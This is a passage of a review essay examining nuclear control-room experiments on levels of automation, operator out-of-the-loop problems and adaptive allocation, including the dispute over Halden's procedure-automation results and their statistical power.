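Subtracting manual replacements from automatic actions gives 10 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C, so A is the most automated. Doing the subtraction in minutes instead gives 16, 30 and 20, which ranks B first. Counting only automatic actions ranks C first, with 20. All three indexes are reasonable, and the data give no reason to prefer one.

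Jamieson and Skraaning offer what they call a pessimistic interpretation, that level of automation and work may be inseparable in real life and that the level may be an abstraction with no root in reality. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that activity logs are a poor measure of the level of automation for a whole scenario. A level applies to a single task, and a scenario contains dozens of tasks at different levels, with no obvious way to add them up. The indexes also counted all device activity alike, so a small controller that ran for an hour could outweigh a protection system that shut down the reactor in a second. The indexes' failure to agree does not show that manual and automatic control of feedwater are indistinguishable.

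Airlines have had a similar problem with whole-system levels. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had defined levels of cockpit automation as a strict hierarchy. Pilots can select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, so many combinations cannot be ranked against each other. Several airlines dropped the hierarchy and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. In the terms used for adaptive allocation, the pilot's choice is an operator-commanded change. Because the airlines' solution relies on changing the allocation of particular functions, the difficulty of ranking whole systems is not an argument against such changes.

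The 1998 result makes it difficult to design an adaptive plant with a single dial running from low to high automation. Turning the dial up would change many devices at once, and designers could disagree about which of two settings was higher. An adaptive system is easier to specify, and easier for a crew to learn, if its designers list who performs each function in each configuration.

### Looking for operators out of the loop

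In 2009, the researchers used HAMBO, the simulator of a Swedish boiling water reactor, to study a plant far more automated than those the operators knew. The automation actively controlled the whole plant, taking it from a cold start to 50% of full reactor power. It also did basic monitoring while the plant's systems were behaving normally. The operators supported the automation when something failed.

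A start-up normally keeps a crew busy, but here the crew mostly watched until a failure required them to step in. In theory, that makes the out-of-the-loop problem likely. Jamieson and Skraaning, whose part of the study was exploratory, expected high automation to produce out-of-the-loop events.

The researchers searched for these events in stages. They first looked through all the human performance data for unusual values that might indicate a crew had lost track of the plant. They could draw on drops in situation awareness or task performance, video and simulator logs, and interviews after the scenarios. A process expert also judged the crew during the run with two buttons, releasing a green one when the crew seemed to fall out of the loop and pressing a red one when it seemed to be back in. Experts reviewed the possible events and kept those that seemed probable. They then examined these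 in more detail to find the true ones.

The search found 17 probable out-of-the-loop events and 127 cases that apparently counted as in the loop. If these were all the cases, about 12% of the 144 were probable out-of-the-loop events before the final review. After that review, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the degradation they had expected under high automation was absent.

This result counts against the strong claim that a highly automated plant will quickly and visibly put a professional crew out of the loop. The automation was more extensive than in any of the student experiments, and the search for such problems drew on several independent kinds of evidence, including live expert judgement. If crews had regularly lost track of the start-up for long periods, it is hard to believe that no one would have noticed.

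It is much weaker evidence that high automation did no harm. The most serious problem is that no crews performed the same start-up mostly by hand, so nobody knows how well they would have understood the plant that way. Laboratory researchers found the harm from automation by comparing groups rather than by observing a single automated group.

Searching for unusual values makes this worse, because a value is unusual only in relation to the others. Suppose that on some measure of awareness, crews would average 80 points in a manual start-up and 70 in an automated one, with a standard deviation of 5 in both. A researcher who flags scores more than two standard deviations below average would flag those under 70 in the manual start-up and those under 60 in the automated one, or about 2% of the scores in each. The results would look equally reassuring, although automation had lowered crews' scores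 by an average of 10 points. The expert with the buttons could in principle notice a general decline, but would need a clear idea of how a crew behaves during a manual start-up with the same faults.

A staged search is also better at removing false alarms than at recovering missed events, because each stage can only lower the count. If crews really fell out of the loop 20 times, and the initial search caught 60% of these, it would pass on 12. If the experts then kept 75% of those, 9 would reach the final review, and the later stages could not recover the other 11. These percentages are invented, since the researchers would have needed to know the true events to measure them.

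The sample size also limits what can be concluded. Even if the final review had rejected all 17 probable events, leaving none in 144 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 2% at 95% confidence, assuming the cases were independent. The actual uncertainty would be larger, because cases from the same crew are not independent. A 2% rate might be acceptable for a slow start-up but not for a tube rupture. In their criticism of Halden's 2002 procedure study, Wickens and colleagues argue that researchers who claim to have found no effect must show that they had enough data to detect one. The same requirement applies here, and an exploratory search with no comparison group cannot really meet it.

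The kind of failure also matters. In the laboratory experiments that showed the clearest drawbacks of automation, the automation stopped working and people had to do its job. In 2009, the operators' role was to support the automation when plant systems failed, which seems closer to assisting than to taking over. Regular failures may even have protected the crews, because stepping in from time to time during the start-up may have helped them in the same way as the period of manual work in the 1996 monitoring experiment. The novelty of the automation may also have kept them alert.

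### One crew with two plants

The 2009 experiment compared three-operator crews controlling one simulated plant with three-operator crews controlling two at the same time. Blackett and colleagues report that the results favoured one plant per crew, although crews with two completed a considerable number of tasks. Surprisingly, operators had better situation awareness when they controlled two plants.

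Blackett and colleagues suggest that the operators may have protected their awareness at the expense of other tasks. The extra workload may also have led them to make more use of the study's special tools for monitoring automation. Or operators with one highly automated plant may have had too little to do, which would fit the argument that adaptive systems should sometimes give work back to people. But the researchers doubled the number of plants instead of returning a task, and overall results got worse even though awareness rose. Designers therefore could not assume that giving operators a task back during a quiet period, such as controlling the feedwater valve, would raise awareness without worsening overall results.

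An earlier Halden study also suggests that the best amount of work per person depends on the plant. Bruce Hallbert and colleagues reported in 2000 that crews of four did better than crews of three in a conventional plant, but crews of two did better than crews of four in an advanced plant simulated in HAMMLAB. Blackett and colleagues conclude from this that staffing has to be decided together with the automation and the design of the control room. The results also suggest that adaptive allocation should not copy a workload threshold from one control room to another, since the same operator may be overloaded in one and idle in the other.

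### The missing adaptive condition

In the 2009 experiment, the automation ran the plant in normal conditions, and operators became more active after a failure because the automation could not deal with the fault. This change was therefore not adaptive by Inagaki's definition, although it looks a little like adaptive allocation. No rule shifted work when the operators were overloaded or bored, or when a different division would have worked better.

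The other experiments are less relevant to adaptive allocation. The transparency experiments changed the display, and the 1998 experiment changed the scenario. In the 2002 procedure experiment, crews worked with several levels of automation, but the researchers assigned those levels. If high automation does no harm to professional crews, that would remove one reason for adaptive allocation. But the experiments do not show whether a crew would cope well with an allocation that kept changing.

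Jamieson and Skraaning have theoretical doubts about choosing a level of automation to suit each situation. They think it risks producing a description of many unique cases, with no general predictions that a designer could use. That is a fair criticism of a theory of automation, but it matters less for an actual control room, where the designers need to know only whether a few specific changes help their own crews.

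HAMMLAB would be well suited to testing this. Crews could handle comparable start-ups with a fixed low level of automation, a fixed high level, and a level that moved between the two as workload changed. In some runs the automation would fail completely, preferably just after taking over a task. Researchers could compare OPAS scores and takeover times across all three conditions, and ask operators at random moments which tasks were theirs. Because crews are scarce, such an experiment might take several years.

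## The Halden procedure automation experiments and the dispute over them

Two other Halden experiments come closer to a controlled test of the routine-failure trade-off. Both used a computerised procedure system, which shows the steps of a procedure on a screen and can check or carry out some of them. The experimenters varied how much the software did and observed how people dealt with a fault. Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed the data and concluded that neither result fitted the trade-off. The researchers who had proposed the trade-off rejected that conclusion, and the dispute was still going on in 2024.

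### FITNESS

FITNESS was a prototype from the French utility Électricité de France, with its own simulator. Operators could choose how far a procedure ran automatically. For example, they could let the computer run a series of routine checks and then do the next few steps by hand. That makes FITNESS a nuclear example of operator-commanded change. According to a review for the NRC, nobody published an evaluation of it, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave some results in their talk on levels of automation. They date the experiment to 2001 in one place and 2002 in another.

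The researchers measured how long the scenario lasted, how long participants took to detect a fault, and how they scored on OPAS, Halden's expert-scored measure of performance. Routine work was more efficient with automated procedures, F(2,10) = 6.80. An F value compares the differences between conditions with the unexplained variation, and one at least this large would occur about 1.4% of the time if automation made no difference. The degree of automation had no significant effect on performance during failures, situation awareness or workload.

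The numbers in brackets also show how small the experiment was. The 2 means that it compared three conditions. If every participant worked in all three, the 10 means that there were six participants, because (3 − 1) × (6 − 1) = 10. If each condition had its own group, there were 13 participants in total.

It is also unclear who the participants were. Jamieson and Skraaning describe them as mostly engineers rather than licensed operators when discussing why the expected effects might be missing, but a table later in the same talk lists them as licensed operators. The table compares experiments in complex work settings, so the label affects how much weight the result deserves.

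The participants worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system, which could have hidden an effect. For example, if the highest setting could carry out 80% of the steps and the lowest 20%, but participants with the highest setting did half of the automated steps themselves, the comparison would really be between 40% and 20% automation. Participants may also have returned to manual work as soon as something looked wrong. That would favour operator-commanded allocation, but only a comparison with participants who had no choice could show it.

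Jamieson and Skraaning also asked whether the boundary between analysing information and choosing actions might explain the result. If all the settings lay on the same side of that boundary, the trade-off would predict only small differences after a failure. A Halden report they quote concluded that measuring the effect of procedure automation would require more sensitive and valid measures. FITNESS therefore supports the claim that automation helps with routine work, but is a weak test of what happens after a failure.

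### A relief valve that stays open

The other experiment took place in HAMMLAB in 2002, on a simulator of a Swedish boiling water reactor. It avoided some of these problems because the participants were licensed operators working in crews. Eight three-operator crews each worked in four conditions, one manual and three with different degrees of automation in a procedure system called COPMA. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020, first published online in 2019), Jamieson and Skraaning used the data to test the trade-off.

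Jamieson and Skraaning described the scenario more fully in 2024. A crew first spent about 30 minutes testing the pressure relief system, which releases steam when the pressure gets too high. The test involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves, which control the larger relief valves, and checking that each relief valve closed again. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The crew could stop the flow by closing a separate block valve.

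A disturbance then activated the relief system. With a relief valve stuck open, the reactor could cool too quickly and lose coolant, so the crew had to close the block valve, ideally at once. Finally, the reactor tripped automatically and the relief system opened again, which exposed the same fault a third time. The scenario had four variants, each with a different stuck valve and disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall or the loss of a cooling pump. The experimenters randomly assigned the variants to the four conditions.

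| Outcome | With more automation | F(3,63) | Share of variation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Response time | No significant effect | – | – |
| Task performance (OPAS) | No significant effect | – | – |
| Workload | No significant effect | – | – |
| Situation awareness | Better | 2.68 | 0.11 overall; 0.30 for a steady rise |
| Self-rated cooperation with the automation | Worse | 14.69 | 0.41 |
| Self-rated out-of-the-loop difficulty | Greater | 5.12 | 0.20 |

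Of all the results, the improvement in situation awareness contradicts the trade-off most directly, but its statistical support is mixed. The F value of 2.68 corresponds to a probability of about 0.054, slightly above the usual limit of 0.05, though the slides round it to 0.05. The slides also give the share of variation explained as 0.30, while the F value implies only 0.11. According to a footnote in Jamieson and Skraaning's response to David Kaber, discussed below, the higher figure comes from a test for a steady rise from the manual condition to the most automated one. That test was clearly significant, and it is a reasonable one to use because the trade-off predicts a steady fall. However, the evidence for some difference among the four conditions is weaker than the 0.30 suggests.

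The analysis appears to have treated the 22 operators as separate participants, because the F values have 63 error degrees of freedom, and (4 − 1) × (22 − 1) = 63. With the eight crews as the units, there would have been 21. Three operators who have just handled the same fault together may give similar answers, so treating them as independent can overstate the certainty of the results. This affects all three significant results, but it matters most for situation awareness, which was already close to the threshold for significance.

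### What the awareness questionnaire measured

The experimenters measured situation awareness with the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ). After a scenario, operators rated how important each of eight process parameters had been, from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important). Experts had judged the parameters in advance, and the experimenters scored each rating only as agreeing or disagreeing with the experts. An operator who agreed on six of the eight would score 75%.

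Wickens and colleagues accept that this may capture one aspect of situation awareness, but not the one most relevant to a failure. An operator can know that a valve's position is important and still not know whether the valve is open or closed. They would have preferred to ask operators for current values during the scenario. They also think IPAQ partly measures general knowledge of the plant.

The second point is weaker than it looks, because the same operators worked in all four conditions. Their general knowledge should have been much the same in each, so it could not easily produce a rise with automation. A more worrying possibility is that the automated procedure drew operators' attention to the parameters it was checking. They would then have agreed with the experts more often, even if they knew no more about the plant's condition.

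Endsley added in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2024 that operators may have worked out what had happened by the end of a scenario, so their answers may not reflect what they knew when the valve first stuck. She also called IPAQ unvalidated. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the stuck valve had kept causing trouble throughout the scenario, so operators did not have to recall a single event. Their reply addresses a concern about memory but not Endsley's concern about timing, because a recurring fault gives operators more chances to understand it before they fill in the questionnaire.

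Jamieson and Skraaning argued that no measure of situation awareness is sufficiently validated for process control. Halden had earlier tracked whether operators looked at the important parts of the displays. In two studies, scores from this method correlated at about 0.5 in magnitude with scores from a questionnaire given while the simulator was paused. Scoring eye movements by hand took too much work, so the researchers designed IPAQ to keep some of the same focus without interrupting the operators. Because the correlations came from the eye-tracking method, they support IPAQ only indirectly. In their talk, Jamieson and Skraaning reported more direct evidence that IPAQ responded to differences between scenarios and worked well in a Halden experiment on teamwork.

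They also accused their critics of a double standard, because the meta-analysis behind the trade-off had accepted indirect measures of awareness. The complaint is fair, because the meta-analysis had counted following wrong advice as poor awareness. But if both kinds of measure are doubtful, that weakens the trade-off's claim about awareness without strengthening the Halden result.

One of Endsley's objections was mistaken. She pointed out that the confidence intervals for the four conditions overlapped a great deal. But when the same people work in every condition, the analysis compares each person or crew with itself, so intervals that include the differences between crews or people can overlap even when the effect is clear. For example, if three crews score 50, 60 and 70 in the manual condition and 55, 66 and 74 with automation, the two sets of scores overlap almost completely even though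 every crew improved.

### Whether the automation failed

Wickens and colleagues' most basic objection is that the valve failed, not the procedure system. They argue that to test the trade-off, the software should have stopped working, suggested a wrong step or missed a critical plant state. They add that an aid that keeps working may help people manage a plant fault, in which case there would be no reason to expect crews with more automation to do worse.

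Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that the stuck valve also stopped the automation, because the conditions for the next step of the procedure were not met. Endsley agreed, since she considered the fault representative of many automation failures. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Jamieson and Skraaning addressed the wider question of what should count as an automation failure.

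The stuck valve is a realistic test of something operators have to do, but it is a mild test of the trade-off. When software stops because a condition is not met, the crew gets a strong hint that something is wrong and roughly where, which they would not get from a wrong instruction presented as correct. The HAMMLAB crews never faced anything like the wrong diagnosis that misled many students in the life-support experiment, so their results do not show whether they would have noticed a bad step, or how well they would have coped if the whole system had gone blank halfway through the procedure.

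Wickens and colleagues also object that the experiment did not measure routine performance, as the 2020 paper states. The experiment could therefore test whether automation caused harm after a fault, but not whether crews gave up a routine benefit to avoid that harm. FITNESS measured both routine performance and performance after a fault, but its sample was much less suitable.

Jamieson and Skraaning also classified the HAMMLAB result inconsistently. Tables in their talk and in their response to Kaber list the absence of an effect on performance as a routine-work result and leave the column for taking over manually empty. In the 2020 paper, they classify the result as failure performance. Either label is defensible, because the procedure system worked as designed while the plant did not, so the result is not a clear test of a claim about the difference between routine and failure performance.

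### The operators' own ratings

The operators reported more difficulty as the automation increased. Wickens and colleagues argued that these reports deserved more weight, because the questions about out-of-the-loop performance came closest to what the study was meant to test. They suspected that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down data that did not fit their argument.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the trade-off does not predict how far out of the loop operators feel. The ratings could reflect unfamiliar software, a dislike of automation or the influence of the experimenters. They added that there would be no reason to run experiments if researchers trusted operators' opinions blindly.

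In 2024, Shayne Loft, a psychologist who studies how people work with automation, agreed with Wickens and colleagues that the ratings mattered. Experienced operators manage their own workload by changing how they work, and they can sense when one more demand would be too much. Their complaints could therefore be an early sign of a problem that the scenarios were not severe enough to expose.

It is plausible that crews made an extra effort to keep up their performance with high automation, but the workload results don't support this explanation. Crews making that effort might also have reported a higher workload, and the experiment found no significant effect on workload. The explanation that the software was unfamiliar is also untested. Researchers could check it by repeating the experiment after crews had used the system for several months. If the difficulty remained, it would be much harder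 to dismiss.

### Why eight crews cannot show that there is no effect

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect. They may also be compatible with a large one. Suppose that crews take 20 seconds longer on average to close the block valve with the most automated procedure than with the manual one, and that this difference varies between crews with a standard deviation of 40 seconds. With eight crews, the 95% confidence interval is:

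20 ± 2.36 × 40 ÷ √8 = 20 ± 33 seconds

The interval runs from 13 seconds faster to 53 seconds slower. It includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. But if a delay of 30 seconds could damage the plant, the experiment would not have shown that the automation was safe.

Based on the same figures, a test with eight crews would find a significant difference only about 23% of the time if the true delay were 20 seconds. Raising this percentage, the test's statistical power, to 80% would take 34 crews, while HAMMLAB had seven in 2023. With eight crews, power would reach 80% only if the true delay were about 46 seconds.

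When Wickens and colleagues asked for evidence of sufficient statistical power, Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) that calculating power from the observed effect is a questionable practice. They are right, because this method always gives low power for a non-significant result. It is still reasonable to ask how large an effect the design could have detected, which can be calculated without using the observed result.

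They also accepted that statistical power may have been somewhat low for response time and task performance, and added comparable data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The effects were still far from significant, with p-values of 0.78 and 0.70. They put the power of this larger analysis at 0.94. Endsley repeated the objection about sample size in 2024 without discussing the additional data.

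The larger analysis makes a big effect on performance less likely. It is harder to say how big an effect, because a power of 0.94 applies only to an effect of a particular size, and the 2024 account of the analysis does not give that size. A power of 0.94 to detect a two-minute delay would mean little if a 30-second delay mattered. The extra scenarios also presumably came from the same crews, so they would improve the estimate of how automation affects each crew, but not the estimate of how much crews differ.

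The design could also have hidden an effect because each variant had its own disturbance, and some disturbances may have been harder than others. Because the experimenters assigned variants to the degrees of automation at random, these differences would have added to the unexplained variation and made an effect of automation harder to find. Jamieson and Skraaning raise this possibility in their talk, but reply that other HAMMLAB experiments with similar methods did find the expected effects. The methods can therefore detect some effects, but perhaps not this one, which may be smaller.

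Endsley objected to the order of the scenarios because all four involved a valve that stayed open, so crews were unlikely to be surprised after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they had randomised the order for each crew, as the design required, though they agreed that a more balanced scheme would have been good practice. Randomising prevents a systematic advantage for any one degree of automation, but it doesn't make the later scenarios as surprising as the first. Only eight of the 32 runs were first encounters with the fault, or about two for each degree of automation. People often miss the first failure of an automated system and then get better at detecting later ones, as Loft pointed out, but a crew in a real plant may only ever see one failure.

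According to Jamieson and Skraaning, the crews did not simply learn the solution. Some discovered that they could use the block valve, some tried less productive approaches and some never solved the problem. The time they took also varied. This is good evidence that the task was not too easy. However, such large differences between crews make an effect of automation harder to detect with only eight crews.

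Endsley also suggested that the crews had no competing tasks and that the display may have made the automation unusually easy to follow. Jamieson and Skraaning said the first claim was wrong because operators had to watch the whole plant and deal with several problems at once, and the three-phase scenario supports them. On the display, they replied that the trade-off is supposed to apply universally, so it cannot be defended by speculating about special circumstances. Endsley takes the trade-off to mean that more automation makes trouble more likely, so in her view one experiment without the effect does not contradict it. But no experiment can count against that claim until someone states how much more likely trouble becomes, and the meta-analysis does not give a figure.

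Loft recommended Bayesian statistics, which can express how strongly the data favour no effect over an effect of a specified size. Jamieson and Skraaning were wary because the result depends partly on what the researchers assume beforehand. Researchers could more simply agree in advance on the longest delay that would not matter for safety, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below it. With the invented figures above, the delay would have been acceptable if the limit were 60 seconds, but the result would have been inconclusive if it were 30.

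### The exchange with Kaber

Jamieson and Skraaning had used the experiment before the 2020 paper, in a broader argument about levels of automation. In 2018 David Kaber, the human factors researcher behind several of the laboratory experiments described earlier, published a position paper on the subject. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he admitted that the experiments gave conflicting results and that the models built on them were imprecise. He still wanted to keep the models because they were useful to designers and nobody had a better replacement, so he proposed making them more detailed.

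Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would help. They thought the models lacked performance data, as the Fitts list did, and a reviewer had warned in 1985 that such data would probably never exist. They also questioned how useful the models were in practice. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect from Schlumberger asked whether anyone in the audience had found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson and Skraaning suggested that the field may have reached a dead end because the concept is faulty. If so, they argued, the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it.

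Their main evidence was a table of their own work and the four experiments from the meta-analysis that had not used students. Most entries were zero, meaning no consistent relation. They concluded that there was little evidence for the trade-off in complex work.

The zeros are less informative than they appear. Jamieson and Skraaning followed the meta-analysis in treating conditions as tied unless they differed significantly, although they had doubts about the method. Under this rule, a small experiment will often score zero whether or not automation has an effect. Endsley looked at the original results for three of the four experiments and found that they leaned towards the trade-off:

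- An experiment with six participants found slower performance with more automation when the automation was unreliable (*p* = 0.16).
- One with three participants per condition found worse performance with high automation (*p* = 0.07).
- One with 20 air traffic controllers found that they did better manually than with an unreliable aid (*p* = 0.14).

None of these is significant alone, but Fisher's method, a standard way of combining probabilities from separate experiments, gives about 0.04 for the three together. This is only an illustration, because the experiments measured different things and the method ignores the direction of each effect. It does show that three results recorded as zeros in a table can all be effects in the same direction. According to Endsley, the controllers also did significantly better with the aid in normal conditions, although the table gives a zero for their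 routine performance.

Jamieson and Skraaning's suspicion that levels of automation may be an abstraction without practical value is also in some tension with their most striking result, that situation awareness rose steadily across four degrees of automation. That result is meaningful only if the four conditions form a scale. They probably do for a single procedure system, since each version can take over more of the same steps. The concept may therefore be useful for comparing versions of one tool, even though researchers could not reliably rank whole scenarios in the 1998 experiment.

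### What remains of the challenge

The strongest claim in the 2020 paper, as Wickens and colleagues quote it, is that the trade-off "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". The two procedure experiments do not support a claim that broad, because one had very few participants and neither showed what happens when the procedure system gives a wrong instruction to a crew that has come to rely on it.

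The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that more automation does not seem to cause a dramatic loss of performance when a licensed crew uses a procedure system and a plant component fails. The larger analysis and the effort to make the scenario realistic both support this. The crews also seem to have kept a good idea of which parameters mattered, though perhaps not of their current values. Anyone applying the trade-off to a control room therefore cannot assume that the effects will be as strong there as they were on students.

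Jamieson and Skraaning sometimes put their case more cautiously. In a passage from the 2020 paper that they quoted again in 2024, they say that realistic experiments have so far shown no reliable pattern of consequences for performance, workload or awareness. Wickens and colleagues say that whether the trade-off applies to complex work remains open. These positions are close, and the disagreement is mostly about what designers should assume in the meantime. Until larger experiments exist, wrongly dismissing the trade-off seems the more important mistake to avoid, because a designer who does so may find out during an accident that the crew cannot take over, whereas wrongly expecting it may lead to extra training or a useful function being left manual.

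The results weaken the argument for returning steps to crews just to keep them involved. But the operators' reports of growing difficulty suggest that some would want to take back steps, as FITNESS allowed. Neither experiment compared operators who had that choice with operators who did not.

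## Other nuclear simulator studies

Idaho National Laboratory came close to making that comparison in 2014 and 2015, but with students and laboratory staff instead of licensed operators. Its review of triggers had favoured letting operators delegate tasks. Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman (2015) explain in *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration* that few earlier studies had compared changeable automation with a middle level of automation. Most had compared only manual and fully automatic work.

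### Letting the operator choose

Both Idaho experiments used a simulated chemical plant with two product streams, which stood in for a small reactor that supplies both electricity and heat. Participants heated water, mixed it with a chemical in two tanks and kept seven levels, temperatures and concentrations within range. They worked in four conditions:

- **Manual:** the participant did everything.
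- **Intermediate:** when a value began to drift, the computer proposed a correction, which the participant could accept or ignore.
- **Operator-commanded:** the participant could hand any of four parts of the process to the computer and take them back, but could automate a later part only if the earlier ones were automatic too.
- **Automatic:** the computer did everything unless the participant switched a pump or valve to manual.

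In the first experiment, 101 psychology students each spent an hour on the task, in only one condition. They did one normal run and one in which a pump failed to start automatically. The operator-commanded and intermediate conditions gave similar results. But many students lost control of the process and never regained it, so the experiment was a poor test of either condition.

*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) describes a more careful second experiment. Sixteen laboratory employees, four of whom had worked as process operators, took part for about ten hours each. Before starting, each had to run the plant by hand for 10 minutes without a safety shutdown. They worked in all four conditions on each of four days. In every 20-minute run, customers' requirements changed twice and a pump fault occurred twice. Some faults reduced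 a pump's flow without any explicit warning, much like the feedwater valve that gradually delivers less water.

| Condition | Seconds out of range in the minute after a change | Seconds out of range in the minute after a fault | Safety shutdowns per fault |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 | 0.06 |
| Intermediate | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.06 |
| Operator-commanded | 2.2 | 11.9 | 0.11 |
| Automatic | 1.0 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

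Each step towards automation improved control after a routine change but worsened it after a fault, a clear example of the routine-failure trade-off. Le Blanc and colleagues concluded that operator command had not avoided this trade-off and had delivered only half of what was expected of it.

Operator command did better than a simple compromise, though. Compared with manual work, full automation saved 7.0 seconds after a change and lost 10.9 seconds after a fault. Operator command achieved 83% of that saving with 56% of the loss. If participants had used full automation for a random share of the time, the two percentages should have been about equal. The advantage may not be real, because Le Blanc and colleagues give averages without significance tests and the participants differed widely. One person had 23 safety shutdowns in 29 faults, nearly half of all the shutdowns that followed faults.

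Some of automation's disadvantage also came from the controls. A participant working by hand had only to adjust the faulty pump, while one using automation first had to switch the pump to manual. That probably took a second or two, so it explains little of the 10.9 seconds. Practice had a larger effect, reducing the average time out of range after a fault from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth. Faults occurred about every 10 minutes, far more often than in a real plant.

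The results for situation awareness are much weaker than the summary of the experiment suggests. Three times in each run, the screen froze and participants answered questions about the plant. When asked what had happened in the last three minutes, they averaged 5.81 out of 6 in the manual condition and 5.73 in the automatic one. When asked which values were currently out of range, they scored 6.83 out of 7 in the manual condition and about 6.95 in the others. Nearly everyone was close to full marks, so these questions could hardly have revealed a difference. The second question was also easier when the automation was keeping everything in range.

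Workload fell steadily as automation increased, and participants rated the operator-commanded version as the most stable and least complex of the four. But people in the intermediate condition also decided from moment to moment how much to leave to the computer, so these results don't quite compare static with adaptive allocation. Oxstrand and colleagues list this as a limitation of the first experiment, and the second kept the same arrangement.

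### Changes on a timetable and changes by an assistant

Jou, Yenn and Yang (2011) used a task closer to nuclear work. Graduate students carried out a simulated reactor shutdown with five levels of automation, which changed on a preset schedule. With more automation, they performed better and had a lower workload, but their situation awareness was poorer. In an earlier study of the same task, *Evaluation of mental workload in automation design for a main control room* (2009), Jou, Yenn and colleagues compared manual with semi-automatic shutdown.

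The 2011 result is what the laboratory research on fixed levels would predict. It provides little evidence about adaptive allocation because, although the level changed during the work, the changes did not depend on whether the student was busy or idle. Kaber and Endsley's 2003 experiment with alternating periods of automation had the same limitation.

The study closest to a direct nuclear trial of adaptive allocation came from IFE in Halden. Bisio and Bloch (2023), in *Impact of Adaptive Automation for Supporting Operation in a Nuclear Power Plant*, tested a prototype that assisted an operator during a normal operating procedure. In their description, adaptive automation would recognise significant situations and help balance the work between the system and the operators. Users accepted the prototype readily, and their feedback was generally positive.

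Acceptance matters because operators can make an unwelcome assistant useless by ignoring it, and some pilots had ridiculed the same idea in the 1970s. But, as Taylor's experiment showed, acceptance is a poor guide to performance. A normal procedure is also an easy test, because the crew can usually pause if the assistant does something odd. Bisio and Bloch call their study explorative, and it leaves open whether the same assistant with fixed settings would have done just as well, or what would happen if it failed halfway through a step.

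More recent experiments have mostly returned to fixed levels of automation. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) had participants carry out a simulated emergency procedure on a computerised procedure system at two levels of automation. The level had a medium effect on several measures of workload, around 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. Workload also tended to be lower than in an earlier study that simulated conventional operation, although the two studies may also have differed in other ways. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, used experiments to check a method for designing automation for steam generator operations. They aimed to find a good division of work rather than to vary it during operation.

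Idaho National Laboratory's *Thermal Dispatch Operator Study* (2024) provides a practical case for some kind of change in allocation. The operators had to divert some of a plant's heat to another use, a manoeuvre the plant would perform daily. Doing it by hand meant operating valves, which was tedious, and constantly checking that each operation had worked. The researchers concluded that the control room would need an additional operator. Because the extra work comes at a known time each day, automation that takes over the valves for that period would meet the need without requiring operators to wear head sensors. A crew large enough to do the job by hand might have too little to do for the rest of the shift.

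### Four hours of watching

Underload is harder to study than overload because participants have to watch a quiet display for long enough to get bored. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran such a study for the NRC. Kristopher Thornburg presented the plan for it to the Halden group in *Automation and HSI Complexity in Advanced Reactors*, and noted that real shifts last 12 hours and can be boring.

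*Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, by Thornburg, Peterse and Liu, reports a study in which 36 people without nuclear experience each watched a simulated reactor for four hours. They recorded some readings every 30 minutes and answered a question from a simulated supervisor every 20 minutes. An alarm sounded after 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours, and the participant had to clear it by following a paper procedure. Only half of the participants could use the internet, phones and books while they waited.

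| Time of alarm | Cleared it, no distractions allowed | Cleared it, distractions allowed | Time left to clear it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 hours | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2.5 hours |
| 2.5 hours | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1.5 hours |
| 3.5 hours | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0.5 hours |

Participants without distractions succeeded significantly more often (14 of 18, against 8 of 18 with distractions). Success also fell as the alarm came later. This could be an effect of the long, dull watch, but participants who waited longer also had less time to respond (last column), because the experiment always ended after four hours. The procedure should have taken about 20 minutes, but those who finished needed 51 on average. A participant with half an hour left could easily fail while working at a speed that would have been fast enough in the first group.

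Thornburg and colleagues acknowledge this bias for the last group, but still conclude that one extra hour of waiting reduced success in the middle group. That group also had an hour less to finish. Separating the two effects would require giving everyone the same amount of time after the alarm.

The video recordings showed that participants spent 49% of their time looking only at the main display, 7% dividing their attention between it and something else, and 44% attending to something else entirely. People without phones or books often looked around the laboratory. The time participants had spent watching before the alarm did not predict how well they dealt with it. In the life-support experiment, too, students had often looked at the right readings and still followed a wrong diagnosis. Measuring where operators look might therefore be a poor way to tell whether they are ready to take over.

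The slow responses may have been due more to the procedures than to boredom. Participants had 10 to 15 minutes of training, and Thornburg and colleagues suspect that the procedures' language and format confused them. Nobody performed the task after a busy period, so the experiment can't show whether giving people more work during the watch would have helped. It is better evidence for keeping distractions out of the control room than for any particular allocation of function.

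### One crew and several reactors

Small modular reactors could combine both problems, with long quiet periods and occasional trouble on several units at once. NuScale has proposed running up to 12 units from one control room. Halden began a research programme on operating such reactors in 2018. *Human Performance in Operation of Small Modular Reactors* (Blackett, Eitrheim and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme's first simulator trial, from 2019. Two participants with experience of conventional plants each ran three simulated reactors alone. The scenarios progressed from quiet monitoring to start-ups and load changes, with faults such as reactor trips and a steam generator tube rupture.

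Both participants managed the three reactors even in the hardest scenarios. Their workload rose when they had tasks on several units, but they still completed the tasks. They never confused one unit with another, an error the researchers had expected. Because the study had only two participants and used a simplified educational simulator, the results are mainly evidence that such experiments are feasible. An error that a trained operator makes once in 50 scenarios would probably not have appeared.

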